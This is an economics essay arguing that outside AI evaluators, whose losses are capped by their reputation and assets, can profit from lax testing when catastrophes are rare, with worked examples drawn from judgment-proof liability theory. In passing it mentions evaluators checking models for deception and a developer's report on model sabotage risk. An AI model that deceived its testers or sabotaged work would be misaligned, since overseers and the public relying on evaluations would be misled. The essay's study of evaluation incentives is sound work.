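# Judgment-proof AI evaluators: when possible harm exceeds everything the evaluator could lose

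## What an AI evaluator does and what it can lose

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's systems, or audits its claims about their safety, and reports its conclusions. Other companies, governments and the public rely on these conclusions because they can rarely see the evidence. So it matters what an evaluator could lose by being wrong, and whether that is enough to make it careful.

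In a hypothetical case, an evaluator with forty staff has ten days to test a developer's new model. It skips the slowest and most expensive tests, finds nothing alarming in the rest, and reports that the model gives no serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer releases the model. A year later, a small group uses it to make a pathogen, and the outbreak kills thousands of people and costs $50 billion. Investigators trace part of the failure to the skipped tests, the clients leave, and the evaluator closes. Its owners lose the firm's cash and perhaps $50 million in expected future profits, while most of the staff find other jobs. Not counting the deaths, everyone else has lost about a thousand times as much as the owners, and closing the evaluator pays for almost none of it.

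### Who tests AI systems, and who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the most capable AI systems. It put METR, a nonprofit evaluator, at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception by AI models, at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) also counts the big accounting firms, which have begun to sell AI audits, and small newcomers that specialise in one law or one technical question. (A gatekeeper is a private party, such as an auditor, that can block misconduct by withholding its approval.) The loss from a ruined reputation is mostly an issue for private evaluators, because a government institute does not depend on profits.

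The developer typically lets the evaluator send questions to the model and read its answers, often with no more access than ordinary customers have. The evaluator's staff run the model through sets of test problems, try to get around its safeguards (red-teaming), and watch for tendencies such as deceiving the user. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Evaluators also have a fraction of the staff and computing power of the developer's own teams. Some engagements are more thorough. When the developer Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR reviewed the company's methods and evidence as well as the models.

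Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies' models in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research, an evaluator, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage come too late for dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access much like an employee's in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

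Philanthropists and AI developers fund evaluators. Evaluators also need developers' goodwill to test models before public release. The two sides negotiate the scope and timing of the tests, and what the evaluator may publish, in contracts that outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues think this may subtly pressure evaluators to soften their findings. They call for research on other arrangements, such as payment by insurers or regulators, but don't yet recommend any. Anthropic holds that evaluators should neither own equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially or operationally. The first condition is easy to meet, but the second is harder while the company controls access to its models. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the field's independence and the state of its science were still in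 question.

Most people who rely on an evaluation cannot check it. Much of the evidence is confidential, often for good reason, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Developers' published reports sometimes omit the method or even the evaluator's name. Many tests depend on unpublished prompts and the skill of particular people, so another laboratory cannot repeat them. A clean result is also weak evidence, because the model may be able to do worse than anything testers found, and an evaluator that barely looked can submit the same report as one that searched hard and found nothing.

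The only other thing an evaluator can lose is its reputation. Financial auditors have long depended on reputation too. Investors never see the details of an audit, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) argues that they judge its credibility by the audit firm's brand.

### Reputation as a bond

A good reputation brings in money, so an owner who can lose it has a reason to behave well. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed this for sellers whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy. A seller who cheats gains once and then loses future sales. Losing those sales hurts the seller only if they would have been profitable, so customers must pay a premium for the threat to work. The future premiums then act like collateral, which a borrower forfeits by failing to repay.

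DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) applied the idea to auditors. In Simunic and Stein's summary of her work, an auditor that bends the rules to please one client risks the profits it earns from its other clients, and those profits are a "collateral bond" against cheating. A large firm with many clients has more to lose than a small one, so it should be more independent.

Brundage and colleagues argue similarly that outside assessors have good reason to be accurate if their conflicts of interest are kept in check, because their reputation depends entirely on accuracy. That seems right as far as it goes, since an evaluator known for missing problems has nothing left to sell.

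Still, reputation disciplines evaluators less than it disciplines ordinary sellers. Klein and Leffler assume that every customer hears about the cheating before the next purchase. That is nearly true of a bad hamburger, but years may pass before anyone learns that a test for a rare catastrophe was poor, and if the catastrophe never comes, perhaps nobody will. Langenbucher lists this among the known weaknesses of reputation as a discipline on gatekeepers, since for many kinds of gatekeeper, market participants cannot reliably detect a failure even afterwards. Evaluators also differ from ordinary sellers in who is harmed by poor work. Someone who buys a shoddy appliance is the victim and stops buying from the seller, whereas a developer that pays for a shoddy evaluation may be content with it, and cares about the evaluator's reputation only because other people do. The victims are members of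 the public, who were never the evaluator's customers.

DeAngelo's version is also weaker when applied to AI, because her bond consists of the profits from all the other clients, and only a few developers take part in outside testing. An evaluator may have two or three clients while an audit firm has hundreds, so the client an evaluator is tempted to please can be a large part of the business it is trying to protect.

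DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. Simunic and Stein also had doubts, finding the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of discovery very vague. An AI evaluator can fail at either discovery or reporting. Lax evaluation here includes both doing less testing than would be worthwhile for society and giving a conclusion more favourable than the tests support.

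### What the bond is worth

The franchise value of an organisation is the present value of the future profits it expects because people trust it. Present value is what the whole stream of profits is worth today, given that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. If the profit is the same every year, the formula is short:

franchise value = yearly profit ÷ discount rate

An evaluator that makes $5 million a year, at a discount rate of 10%, has a franchise value of $5 million ÷ 0.10 = $50 million, because $50 million in an account that pays 10% yields $5 million a year forever. Klein and Leffler value a seller's brand in the same way, dividing the yearly premium by the interest rate. Halving the discount rate to 5% would double the value to $100 million. An evaluator that expects to grow has more to lose than this formula gives.

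Suppose this evaluator bills $20 million a year and spends $15 million. If it closes, both the billings and the spending stop, so its owners lose $5 million a year. Revenue therefore greatly overstates the loss. The evaluator's cash and computers are separate from the value of its name, because it would own them even if nobody trusted it.

A scandal destroys only part of the $50 million. Klein and Leffler separate sunk costs, which are worth nothing outside the firm, from salvageable ones, which the owner can recover by putting the resources to another use. Much of what an evaluator has is salvageable. Other employers want its programmers and biologists, and its testing software runs just as well under a new name. Say the owners could turn the team to ordinary software security work after the scandal and still make $2 million a year. Then the scandal costs them $3 million a year, which is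 worth $30 million at the same 10%. This $30 million is the reputational bond, the part of franchise value that the evaluator would lose if people found out that it had done bad work.

The evaluator's stake, B, is the bond plus the assets a court could reach, and it is the most the evaluator can lose. With $4 million in reachable assets, B in this example is $34 million. Many private evaluators are nonprofits, so they would lose future grants, contracts and access to models rather than profits for owners. Those losses are harder to price, but they also have a limit.

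The owner of a reputation can also choose to use it up for profit. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) argues that a rational gatekeeper treats its reputation as one asset among others and runs it down whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so. Legal scholars had previously assumed that gatekeepers would always protect their reputations. On Partnoy's view, having a valuable reputation to lose discourages bad work but does not rule it out when the gain is large enough.

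### Judgment-proof evaluators

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for harm that a court holds, or could hold, it liable for. An uninsured driver who owns $10,000 and causes $200,000 of injuries is judgment-proof for the remaining $190,000. In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell modelled how this weakens the motive to take care. The problem is not confined to people with little money. Partnoy and another law professor, John Coffee, both wanted auditors to bear strict liability for their clients' false statements, meaning that the auditors would pay even if they had been careful. They disagreed about, among other things, how likely each proposal was to bankrupt the audit firms.

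The loss from a damaged reputation is also capped, because an evaluator can lose no more than all of its clients. An evaluator with $34 million at stake loses $34 million whether the disaster costs $100 million or $50 billion. The argument that carelessness can be profitable starts from this cap.

Lax evaluation saves the evaluator money now and may bring a satisfied client back. The evaluator has to weigh that gain only against the added risk of losing its stake, because it cannot lose more than that. If the gain is worth more to it than the added risk, lax evaluation is profitable, however far the harm exceeds the stake.

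## Why a limited ability to pay weakens care

Economists worked out the effect of a capped loss for ordinary accidents, where the cap is the wealth of the person who causes the harm. Summers (1983) analyzed this effect in a law-review comment, *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*. Shavell (1986) built a more general model in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, which allows for people who dislike risk and people who can buy insurance. Most later work starts from Shavell's model, and it fits an evaluator fairly well if the evaluator's stake replaces the injurer's assets.

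### Shavell's model

The model has an injurer, who may cause an accident, and victims, who can do nothing to prevent it. The injurer chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. An accident causes the same harm, H, however careful the injurer was. The injurer's assets, y, are less than H.

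Society bears both the cost of care and the harm from accidents. Efficient care is the level of x that makes the expected total as small as possible:

expected cost to society = x + p(x)H

Care is efficient when spending one more dollar on it would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar. Below that level, the next dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, so it would be worth spending.

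Under strict liability, an injurer that could pay in full would face the same sum as society and would choose efficient care. A judgment-proof injurer loses only y after an accident. If it cares only about its average costs, it minimises a smaller sum:

expected cost to the injurer = x + p(x)y

When the injurer's assets y are 30% of the harm H, any fall in the probability of an accident is worth only 30% as much to the injurer as to society, so the injurer stops spending on care sooner. If its assets are low enough, even the first dollar of care saves it less than a dollar, and it takes no care.

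In the strict-liability half of Shavell's Proposition 1, an injurer takes no care when its assets are very low, and takes more as they rise. An injurer that is indifferent to risk takes efficient care only when its assets cover the whole harm. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004) uses two simple formulas that make it easy to calculate how far care falls short. With a harm of 10 and assets of 2, efficient care would reduce the probability of an accident to 10%, but the injurer takes only enough care to reduce it to 50%.

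### Why a negligence rule works better

A negligence rule makes an injurer pay only if it took less than the required care. Suppose the courts require efficient care. An injurer that complies pays only for its care, even if an accident happens, while one that doesn't comply risks losing y.

The rest of Proposition 1 concerns this rule. An injurer with few assets ignores the requirement and takes only as much care as it would under strict liability. With enough assets, it switches to efficient care, and Shavell proved that the switch happens at an asset level below the harm. If an injurer's assets exactly equal the harm, being careless has an expected cost of at least the cost of efficient care plus the expected harm that remains, because efficient care minimizes the sum of the two. If the injurer complies, it bears only the cost of care. Complying is therefore cheaper by at least the expected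 remaining harm, so it stays cheaper for an injurer with somewhat fewer assets.

*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) explains the advantage of a negligence rule in terms of subsidies. A careless injurer that can't pay in full leaves part of the harm with its victims, which subsidizes carelessness. A negligence rule also subsidizes careful injurers, because they leave all the remaining harm with their victims, and this counteracts the subsidy for carelessness.

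Shavell illustrates the cap with an injurer who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm. Suppose this injurer can buy a precaution for $4,000 that cuts the probability of an accident from 15% to 5%. The precaution saves society 10% of $100,000, or $10,000, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, it saves the injurer only 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so the injurer skips it. Under negligence, only a careless injurer is liable, so the precaution removes the entire expected loss of 15% of $30,000, or $4,500, and the injurer buys it. With assets of $20,000, that expected loss falls to $3,000, and the injurer skips the precaution under both rules.

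| Injurer's assets | What the precaution saves the injurer under strict liability | What it saves under negligence | Does the injurer pay $4,000 for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | Under neither rule |
| $30,000 | $3,000 | $4,500 | Only under negligence |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | Under both rules |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | Under both rules |

Negligence leads the injurer to take the precaution here once it owns about $26,700, and strict liability does so once it owns $40,000. Strict liability can work with assets well below the harm because this precaution is all or nothing and saves society 2.5 times its cost. If the injurer's assets were only 30% of the harm, strict liability would lead it to take a precaution only if that precaution saved society more than 3.3 times its cost, so it would not take this one. Limited assets therefore do the least damage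 when care costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

A court can sometimes get more care by setting a lower standard. The injurer with $20,000 would pay up to $3,000 to escape liability, so it would ignore a demand for the $4,000 precaution but take a weaker one costing $2,500. Ganuza and Gomez prove that when an injurer is too poor to follow the efficient standard, the best standard is the strictest one it will still follow. They concede that this fails if injurers can choose how much they own, because a lower standard for poor firms rewards firms for keeping their assets low. With that caveat, a small evaluator might follow a modest code of practice but ignore a demanding one.

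### When negligence loses its advantage

A negligence rule works only if courts can tell how careful the injurer was. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that courts can't require care they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Injurers then have too little reason to take that care, whereas strict liability would still give them a reason if they could pay for the harm. An evaluator's work involves a lot of care that courts can't easily observe. A court could establish whether an evaluator ran a particular set of tests, but it would be harder to establish how hard the staff tried to get around a model's safeguards. The same problem arises if reputation works like a negligence rule, with the public forgiving an evaluator that was careful but unlucky.

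Causation is a more serious problem for the rule. In the example, a careless injurer has 15 accidents in every 100 cases, but 5 of them would have happened even with the precaution. In the calculation above, the injurer pays for all 15. If the courts don't hold it liable for the 5 that care would not have prevented, a careless injurer has only a 10% chance of losing $30,000. The expected loss is then $3,000, the same as under strict liability, and the injurer skips the precaution.

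Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that this holds generally in Shavell's model. Once courts apply this test of causation, negligence produces no more care than strict liability. In his earlier paper with de Geest, Dari-Mattiacci had expected negligence to keep its advantage. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the comparison also depends on whether injurers dislike risk. Injurers who dislike risk may take more care under strict liability, because it makes them more likely to have to pay.

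Shavell knew of this version of the rule but did not adopt it, mainly because courts often know too little to calculate what the harm would have been with due care. That may be right for many accidents, but an AI evaluator that skipped some tests could naturally argue in its defence that the tests would probably have missed the danger anyway. The less reliable such tests are in general, the more plausible this argument is.

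### Too much of the risky activity

A cap on losses also encourages people to do dangerous things that they should not do at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in harm, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't. It may then also spend too little on safety. Even if it spends enough, building the plant may still have been a mistake.

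Suppose a nuclear accident would cost $5 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but a utility that can lose at most $100 million counts only $100,000 of it. If nuclear power is $1 million a year cheaper for the utility than coal, the utility builds the nuclear plant and leaves society about $4 million a year worse off.

Negligence does not solve this problem, even for injurers who can pay in full. In the example with the $4,000 precaution, a careful injurer still has a 5% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. The activity therefore costs society $9,000 each time, $4,000 for the precaution plus $5,000 in expected harm. Someone who gains only $6,000 from the activity should not do it. Under negligence, a careful injurer bears only the $4,000 and goes ahead. Under strict liability, an injurer with ample assets would bear the full $9,000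 and would not go ahead. An injurer with only $30,000 would skip the precaution under strict liability, expect to lose $4,500, and go ahead, at a cost to society of $15,000. Negligence still does better when the injurer is poor, but only because it leads the injurer to take more care.

For an evaluator, the activity is taking on the work and giving a conclusion at all. Suppose a developer offers ten days of access when the question needs three months. An evaluator that runs every test it can in ten days has been careful in one sense, but it may still have been wrong to give a conclusion that others would rely on. If it bore the full expected harm, it would more often refuse the work or report only that it could not reach a conclusion.

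### Being unable to pay and escaping detection

Injurers also avoid paying when nobody identifies them, when victims can't prove what caused the harm, or when the deadline for a claim has passed. Summers and Shavell did not separate these cases from insolvency, and the distinction makes no difference in their model. An injurer whose assets are 30% of the harm expects to pay 30% of it after an accident, as does an injurer with ample assets and a 70% chance of escaping detection. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the two because insolvency caps the payment, while a chance of escape reduces the expected payment by the same proportion whatever the size of the harm. An injurer with $30,000 in assets and an even chance of escape benefits from both, and expects to lose only $15,000 per accident.

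The right remedy depends on whether injurers escape liability or cannot pay in full. If they escape half the time, courts can double the damages for those they catch, so that the expected payment again equals the harm. Higher damages give no further reason for care to an injurer that would already lose everything it has. Shavell discussed several remedies, including compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on insurance for frontier AI, treats the judgment-proof problem as the standard argument for making insurance compulsory.

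When accidents vary in size, courts can sometimes preserve the incentive to take care even if the injurer can't pay for the largest ones. Suppose half of accidents cause $10,000 of harm and the other half $40,000, an average of $25,000. An injurer with $30,000 pays for the small accidents in full but only $30,000 for each large one, so it pays $20,000 on average, $5,000 less than the average harm. If courts instead charge it $25,000 after every accident, its average payment equals the average harm. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that this works only if the injurer's assets are at least as large as the average harm. That condition is demanding for an evaluator, because a few very large disasters can push the average far above its stake even if most of its mistakes do little damage.

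An injurer can also be too poor to be worth suing. Miceli and Segerson (2002) add legal costs to the model in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. Victims don't sue if the legal costs would use up everything the injurer has, so an injurer with very little takes no care and faces no lawsuits. The same problem affects the part of an evaluator's stake that a court could reach. But the evaluator's reputation can collapse without a lawsuit if people learn what went wrong.

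Sometimes the law limits how much an injurer must pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which limited the liability of an onshore facility to $350 million. Such a cap weakens care just as insolvency does, even if the company could pay for all the damage. The obvious remedy is to raise or abolish the cap, but that does not help when the injurer lacks the money. Other laws require the injurer to pay only a fraction of the harm, which affects care in the same way as a chance of escaping liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's example is a 1995 US law on securities lawsuits, under which an auditor pays only a share of the harm.

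### When the cost of care comes out of the assets at risk

Shavell assumed that taking care does not reduce the assets that victims could claim. That is true when a driver stays alert, but a railway that installs crossing gates has less money left for victims. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that injurers who spend their assets on care may take too much of it.

Miceli and Segerson point out that if an injurer spends a dollar on care and then has an accident that bankrupts it, it would have lost that dollar anyway. The dollar is a real cost only when no accident happens, so its expected cost is 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. When that probability is 20%, a dollar of care costs the injurer 80 cents, and the victims in effect pay the rest. As an injurer's assets rise from zero, it first takes too little care and later too much. It settles at the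 efficient level only when it can pay for both the care and the harm.

This discount on care matters little for rare catastrophes. If the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000, a dollar of care costs the injurer 99.9 cents. By Miceli and Segerson's equations, the injurer would spend too much on care only if its remaining assets exceeded 99.9% of the harm. An evaluator whose stake is a small fraction of the harm is far below that threshold. Also, most of its stake is its reputation, which it can't spend on tests.

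### Precautions that make an accident smaller

In Shavell's model, care changes only the probability of an accident, as a pilot's care does for a plane crash. Other precautions reduce only the harm, as lifeboats do in a shipwreck. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that an injurer who may be judgment-proof takes either the efficient level of this second type of care or none.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) compares two ways in which an injurer with assets of 100 can be careless. Both raise the expected harm from 12 to 24. In the first, the probability of an accident that does 120 of harm rises from 10% to 20%, and the injurer's own expected loss doubles from 10 to 20. In the second, the probability stays at 10% but the harm rises from 120 to 240. The injurer's expected loss stays at 10 because it loses all its assets in either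 accident.

An injurer may risk a larger accident even if it could pay for a smaller one in full. Suppose a shipowner has assets of 150 and a 10% chance of a shipwreck, and lifeboats costing 6 would cut the harm from 240 to 120. With lifeboats, the owner expects to pay 6 plus 10% of 120, or 18. Without them, the owner has a 10% chance of losing all 150, an expected loss of 15. The owner therefore doesn't buy the lifeboats, although they would reduce expected harm by 12 at a cost of 6. Under strict liability, the owner would need assets of 180 before lifeboats were worth buying, whereas 60 would be enough under negligence, because an owner who bought them would not be liable for the remaining harm.

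The same shipowner may then spend too much on navigation. Without lifeboats, any shipwreck means bankruptcy, so the owner has more reason to avoid one. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect. Total spending on safety can look generous even though the ship has no lifeboats.

Suppose an evaluator has time to test for only one of two dangers, either of which would cost it its whole stake. The dangers are equally likely and equally easy to find, but one would do fifty times as much damage as the other. The stake gives the evaluator no reason to prefer the test for the worse danger. If the test for the lesser danger is slightly cheaper, the evaluator saves money by running that one.

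## How a capped stake can make lax evaluation pay

In Shavell's model, an evaluator's cost of care is the extra cost of careful evaluation over lax evaluation. But an evaluator also has a motive that Shavell's injurer lacks, because leniency may please the client. With that addition, the argument has five premises:

1. An evaluator can lose at most its stake, B, however much harm follows from its mistake.
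2. It loses the stake only if a catastrophe happens and people trace the failure to it. Once a catastrophe has happened, the probability of this is q.
3. Careful evaluation costs c more than lax evaluation. Lax evaluation also brings the evaluator a gain, g, such as a client that returns.
4. Catastrophes are rare even when evaluation is lax, so careful evaluation lowers their probability by only a small amount, Δ.
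5. The evaluator does whatever leaves it better off on average.

So if a catastrophe is rare enough, the evaluator does better by being lax, however large the harm, H, would be. The premises leave out some things that matter in practice, such as leaks that expose lax work before anything goes wrong, and staff who would rather work carefully at a loss than help cause a disaster.

### What rigour is worth to the evaluator and to society

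Suppose an evaluator is deciding how to carry out one evaluation. Careful work costs it c and means giving up g. In return, the probability of a catastrophe falls by Δ, and a catastrophe would cost the evaluator its stake with probability q. Rigour therefore pays the evaluator only if

c + g ≤ Δ × q × B

Society also bears the cost c, but it avoids the whole of the harm. Rigour is worth its cost to society if

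c ≤ Δ × H

H does not appear in the evaluator's condition, and this is the core of the argument.

The gain from laxity, g, is missing from society's condition because it is mostly a transfer. If a developer rewards a lenient evaluator with its next contract, a stricter evaluator loses that contract, and society is no richer. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes how this gain would arise among independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit or certify AI developers. An IVO that wants repeat business from developers has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer that can choose among IVOs will find a lenient one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warned that companies "opinion-shop" for lenient auditors. It also noted that testing advanced systems takes a lot of computing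 power and expertise, and that looking for problems may not be profitable even when building the systems is.

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, formally model the cost of rigorous AI auditing. High-quality auditors spend more on tools and staff and have some chance of catching an unsafe developer, while low-quality auditors catch nobody. Bova et al. assume that high-quality auditing loses money and low-quality auditing breaks even, on the grounds that high-quality auditors would already be common if the work were profitable. Without government help, every auditor in the model then chooses low quality, even where society would gain from better audits. These auditors have no reputation to lose, so the model doesn't show whether a valuable reputation would change their choice.

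Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, derived a condition for managers that is very close to the evaluator's. Their manager runs a business in which a rare accident would do more damage than the manager could ever pay for. Care makes accidents less frequent, but nobody else can observe it, and a careless manager enjoys a private benefit. The manager takes care only if an accident costs the manager personally at least

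private benefit from carelessness ÷ reduction in the accident rate

The damage to everyone else determines whether care is worthwhile for society, but this formula does not include it. Biais and colleagues have in mind an oil spill, which can ruin a coastline while hardly affecting the manager of the oil company.

### An example with a trillion-dollar catastrophe

Suppose an evaluator has a stake of $50 million. A careful evaluation would cost it an extra $1 million, and a lenient one would bring it $1 million in extra business. Careful work would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, and people would certainly trace the failure to the evaluator (q = 1).

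Rigour reduces the evaluator's expected loss by $5,000 (0.01% of $50 million) but costs it $2 million, including lost business. It reduces society's expected loss by $100 million (0.01% of $1 trillion) at a cost of $1 million. On these numbers, the evaluator turns down a precaution whose benefit to society is a hundred times its cost.

If the harm were $10 trillion, careful work would save society $1 billion in expected harm, and it would still save the evaluator $5,000.

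The evaluator might be lax for a very long time without regretting it. Suppose it carries out four such evaluations a year and is lax in all of them. It gains $8 million a year and raises the annual risk of a catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. At that rate, careful work would prevent one catastrophe every 2,500 years on average.

Rearranging the evaluator's condition gives the stake at which rigour would begin to pay:

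B = (c + g) ÷ (Δ × q)

Here that is $2 million ÷ 0.0001, or $20 billion, which is 400 times what the evaluator has. Making evaluators somewhat more profitable would barely help. Bova et al. find that if a government pays every auditor the same amount because it can't tell good ones from bad, the payment has no effect on quality. In this example it would have a slight effect, because the evaluator would lose the payment if its reputation collapsed. An extra $1 million of profit a year, at a discount rate of 10%, adds $10 million to the stake, which makes a careful evaluation worth $1,000 more to the evaluator.

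### Why the catastrophe must also be rare

An evaluator whose stake is smaller than the possible harm may still test carefully. Suppose the same evaluator is testing an AI product for a security flaw that criminals would probably find within a year. The flaw would do $500 million of harm, ten times the evaluator's stake, and careful testing would lower the probability of that harm by 10 percentage points. Careful testing now saves the evaluator an expected $5 million (10% of its $50 million stake) and still costs $2 million, so the evaluator does it.

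In both examples, the cap gives the evaluator less reason to be careful than society would want. Whether it is careful anyway depends on Δ, the amount by which rigour lowers the probability of disaster. With a stake of $50 million and $2 million to gain from laxity, the evaluator is careful if Δ is at least 4 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, society should want the evaluator to be careful once Δ reaches one in a million. Between those two values, the evaluator is lax when it should be careful. A larger possible harm lowers the bottom of this range, because smaller reductions in risk then justify careful work, but it doesn't change the evaluator's own threshold of 4 percentage points.

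Δ can't exceed the probability of catastrophe after a lax evaluation. If that probability is below 4%, even an evaluation that removed the danger completely would not pay. Δ may be much smaller, because careful tests can miss the danger and a developer can release the model despite a bad result.

Ordinary financial auditing shows the same arithmetic giving a better answer. In McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, a client whose finances turn out to be bad can offer its auditor a bribe to keep quiet. If the client later fails, an investigation always reveals the truth and the auditor has to leave the industry. The smallest bribe that a reputable auditor will accept is

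probability that the client fails × value of the auditor's future fees

Suppose an auditor would lose future fees worth $50 million if it lied about a client in bad condition and the client then failed. If the client has an even chance of failing, the auditor won't lie for less than $25 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the auditor would lie for $5,000. These amounts don't depend on how much the client's lenders would lose. Reputation can still keep auditors honest, because companies in bad condition fail quite often. An evaluator that wrongly clears a dangerous AI system may have much less to fear, because the system may never cause a catastrophe.

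The evaluator's condition assumes that a catastrophe ruins a careful evaluator as surely as a lax one. If the public instead forgave careful evaluators, as under a negligence rule, rigour would be more attractive, but the rarity of catastrophes would still limit the benefit. If a lax evaluation leaves a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, complete forgiveness would make rigour worth $25,000 to a firm with $50 million at stake. That is five times the $5,000 in the original example but still far below $2 million.

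If a disaster is rare enough, careful evaluation is not worth its cost to society either. Suppose $1 million of extra testing lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in ten million. The testing then saves only $100,000 in expected harm, so an evaluator that skips it is not lax in the sense used here.

### How much care a given stake buys

Real evaluators choose how much to spend on an evaluation, and a simple formula shows how that amount depends on the stake. Let x be the money spent on rigour, and suppose the probability of a catastrophe falls as spending rises:

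p(x) = p0 × e^(−kx)

Here p0 is the probability with no spending on rigour, e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly spending lowers the risk. If k is 1 per $1 million, each extra $1 million removes about 63% of the remaining probability. For simplicity, we assume that people always trace a failure to the evaluator (q = 1) and that leniency brings no extra business (g = 0).

The evaluator chooses x to make its expected cost as small as possible:

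x + p0 × e^(−kx) × B

Another dollar of spending reduces the evaluator's expected loss by k × p0 × e^(−kx) × B dollars. It pays to keep spending until that figure has fallen to 1. Setting the expression equal to 1 and solving for x gives

evaluator's spending = ln(k × p0 × B) ÷ k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k × p0 × B is below 1, even the first dollar saves the evaluator less than a dollar, so it spends nothing. The amount that is best for society comes from the same calculation with H in place of B:

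best spending for society = ln(k × p0 × H) ÷ k

When both amounts are positive, subtracting one from the other gives the shortfall:

shortfall = ln(H ÷ B) ÷ k

Suppose the harm is $1 trillion, p0 is 1%, and k is 1 per $1 million. These values of p0 and k are invented for illustration.

| Evaluator's stake | Spending on rigour | Probability of catastrophe that remains | Expected harm that remains |
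|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Nothing | 1% | $10 billion |
| $1 billion | $2.3 million | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $4.6 million | 0.01% | $100 million |
| $1 trillion (equal to the harm) | $9.2 million | 0.0001% | $1 million |

The last row is also the best outcome for society, since an evaluator that could lose as much as everyone else would choose what is best for everyone. An evaluator with $50 million at stake spends nothing on rigour because the first dollar would save it only 50 cents, even though that dollar would save society $10,000.

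An evaluator with $1 billion at stake spends $6.9 million less than would be best for society, which raises the expected harm by about $1 billion. If the possible harm were ten times larger, the best amount to spend would rise by only $2.3 million. The evaluator would spend the same as before, so the remaining expected harm would also be ten times larger.

Under the formula, an evaluator spends nothing on rigour until its stake exceeds 1 ÷ (k × p0), or $100 million with these numbers. Raising its stake from $5 million to $50 million would therefore not make it any more careful. Above the threshold, each tenfold increase in the stake removes nine-tenths of the remaining expected harm, even when the stake is still far smaller than the possible harm.

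The threshold is higher when harm is rarer. If p0 were 0.01% instead of 1%, an evaluator would need $10 billion at stake before it spent anything on rigour, while the socially optimal amount would still be $4.6 million.

The exponential formula probably overstates how much evaluation can reduce risk. It implies that each additional dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk, but an evaluator may run out of useful tests long before the risk falls to one in a million. If so, society's best spending is lower than $9.2 million and more of the harm is unpreventable. The result for the evaluator with $50 million doesn't change, because that evaluator spends nothing.

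### When the evaluator may escape blame

So far people have always traced the catastrophe to the evaluator. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combined the cap on losses with a chance of escape. An injurer in that model expects to pay, after an accident,

q × (the harm or the injurer's assets, whichever is smaller)

where q is the probability that anyone sues. As the harm grows, the injurer takes more care until the harm equals its assets, and beyond that point its care stays the same. Besides harm that is hard to trace, Shavell mentions harm spread thinly over many victims as a reason why q may be below 1.

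For an evaluator, q covers lost clients as well as lawsuits. Tracing the failure to the evaluator is the bigger difficulty. The developer ran its own tests and decided to release the model, other evaluators may have cleared it too, and somebody else may have misused it. The evaluator's report probably said only that certain tests found nothing. If the tests and the contract are confidential, outsiders may never learn how thorough the work was.

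A chance of escaping blame has the same effect as a smaller stake, so qB replaces B in the formulas above. An evaluator with $1 billion at stake and a 50% chance of escape behaves as if it had $500 million at stake. It spends $1.6 million on rigour instead of $2.3 million, and the remaining expected harm doubles to $2 billion. With a 90% chance of escape, it behaves as if it had $100 million at stake and spends nothing on rigour. In the earlier example with the $50 million stake, a 50% chance of escape cuts the value of rigour to the evaluator from $5,000 to $2,500.

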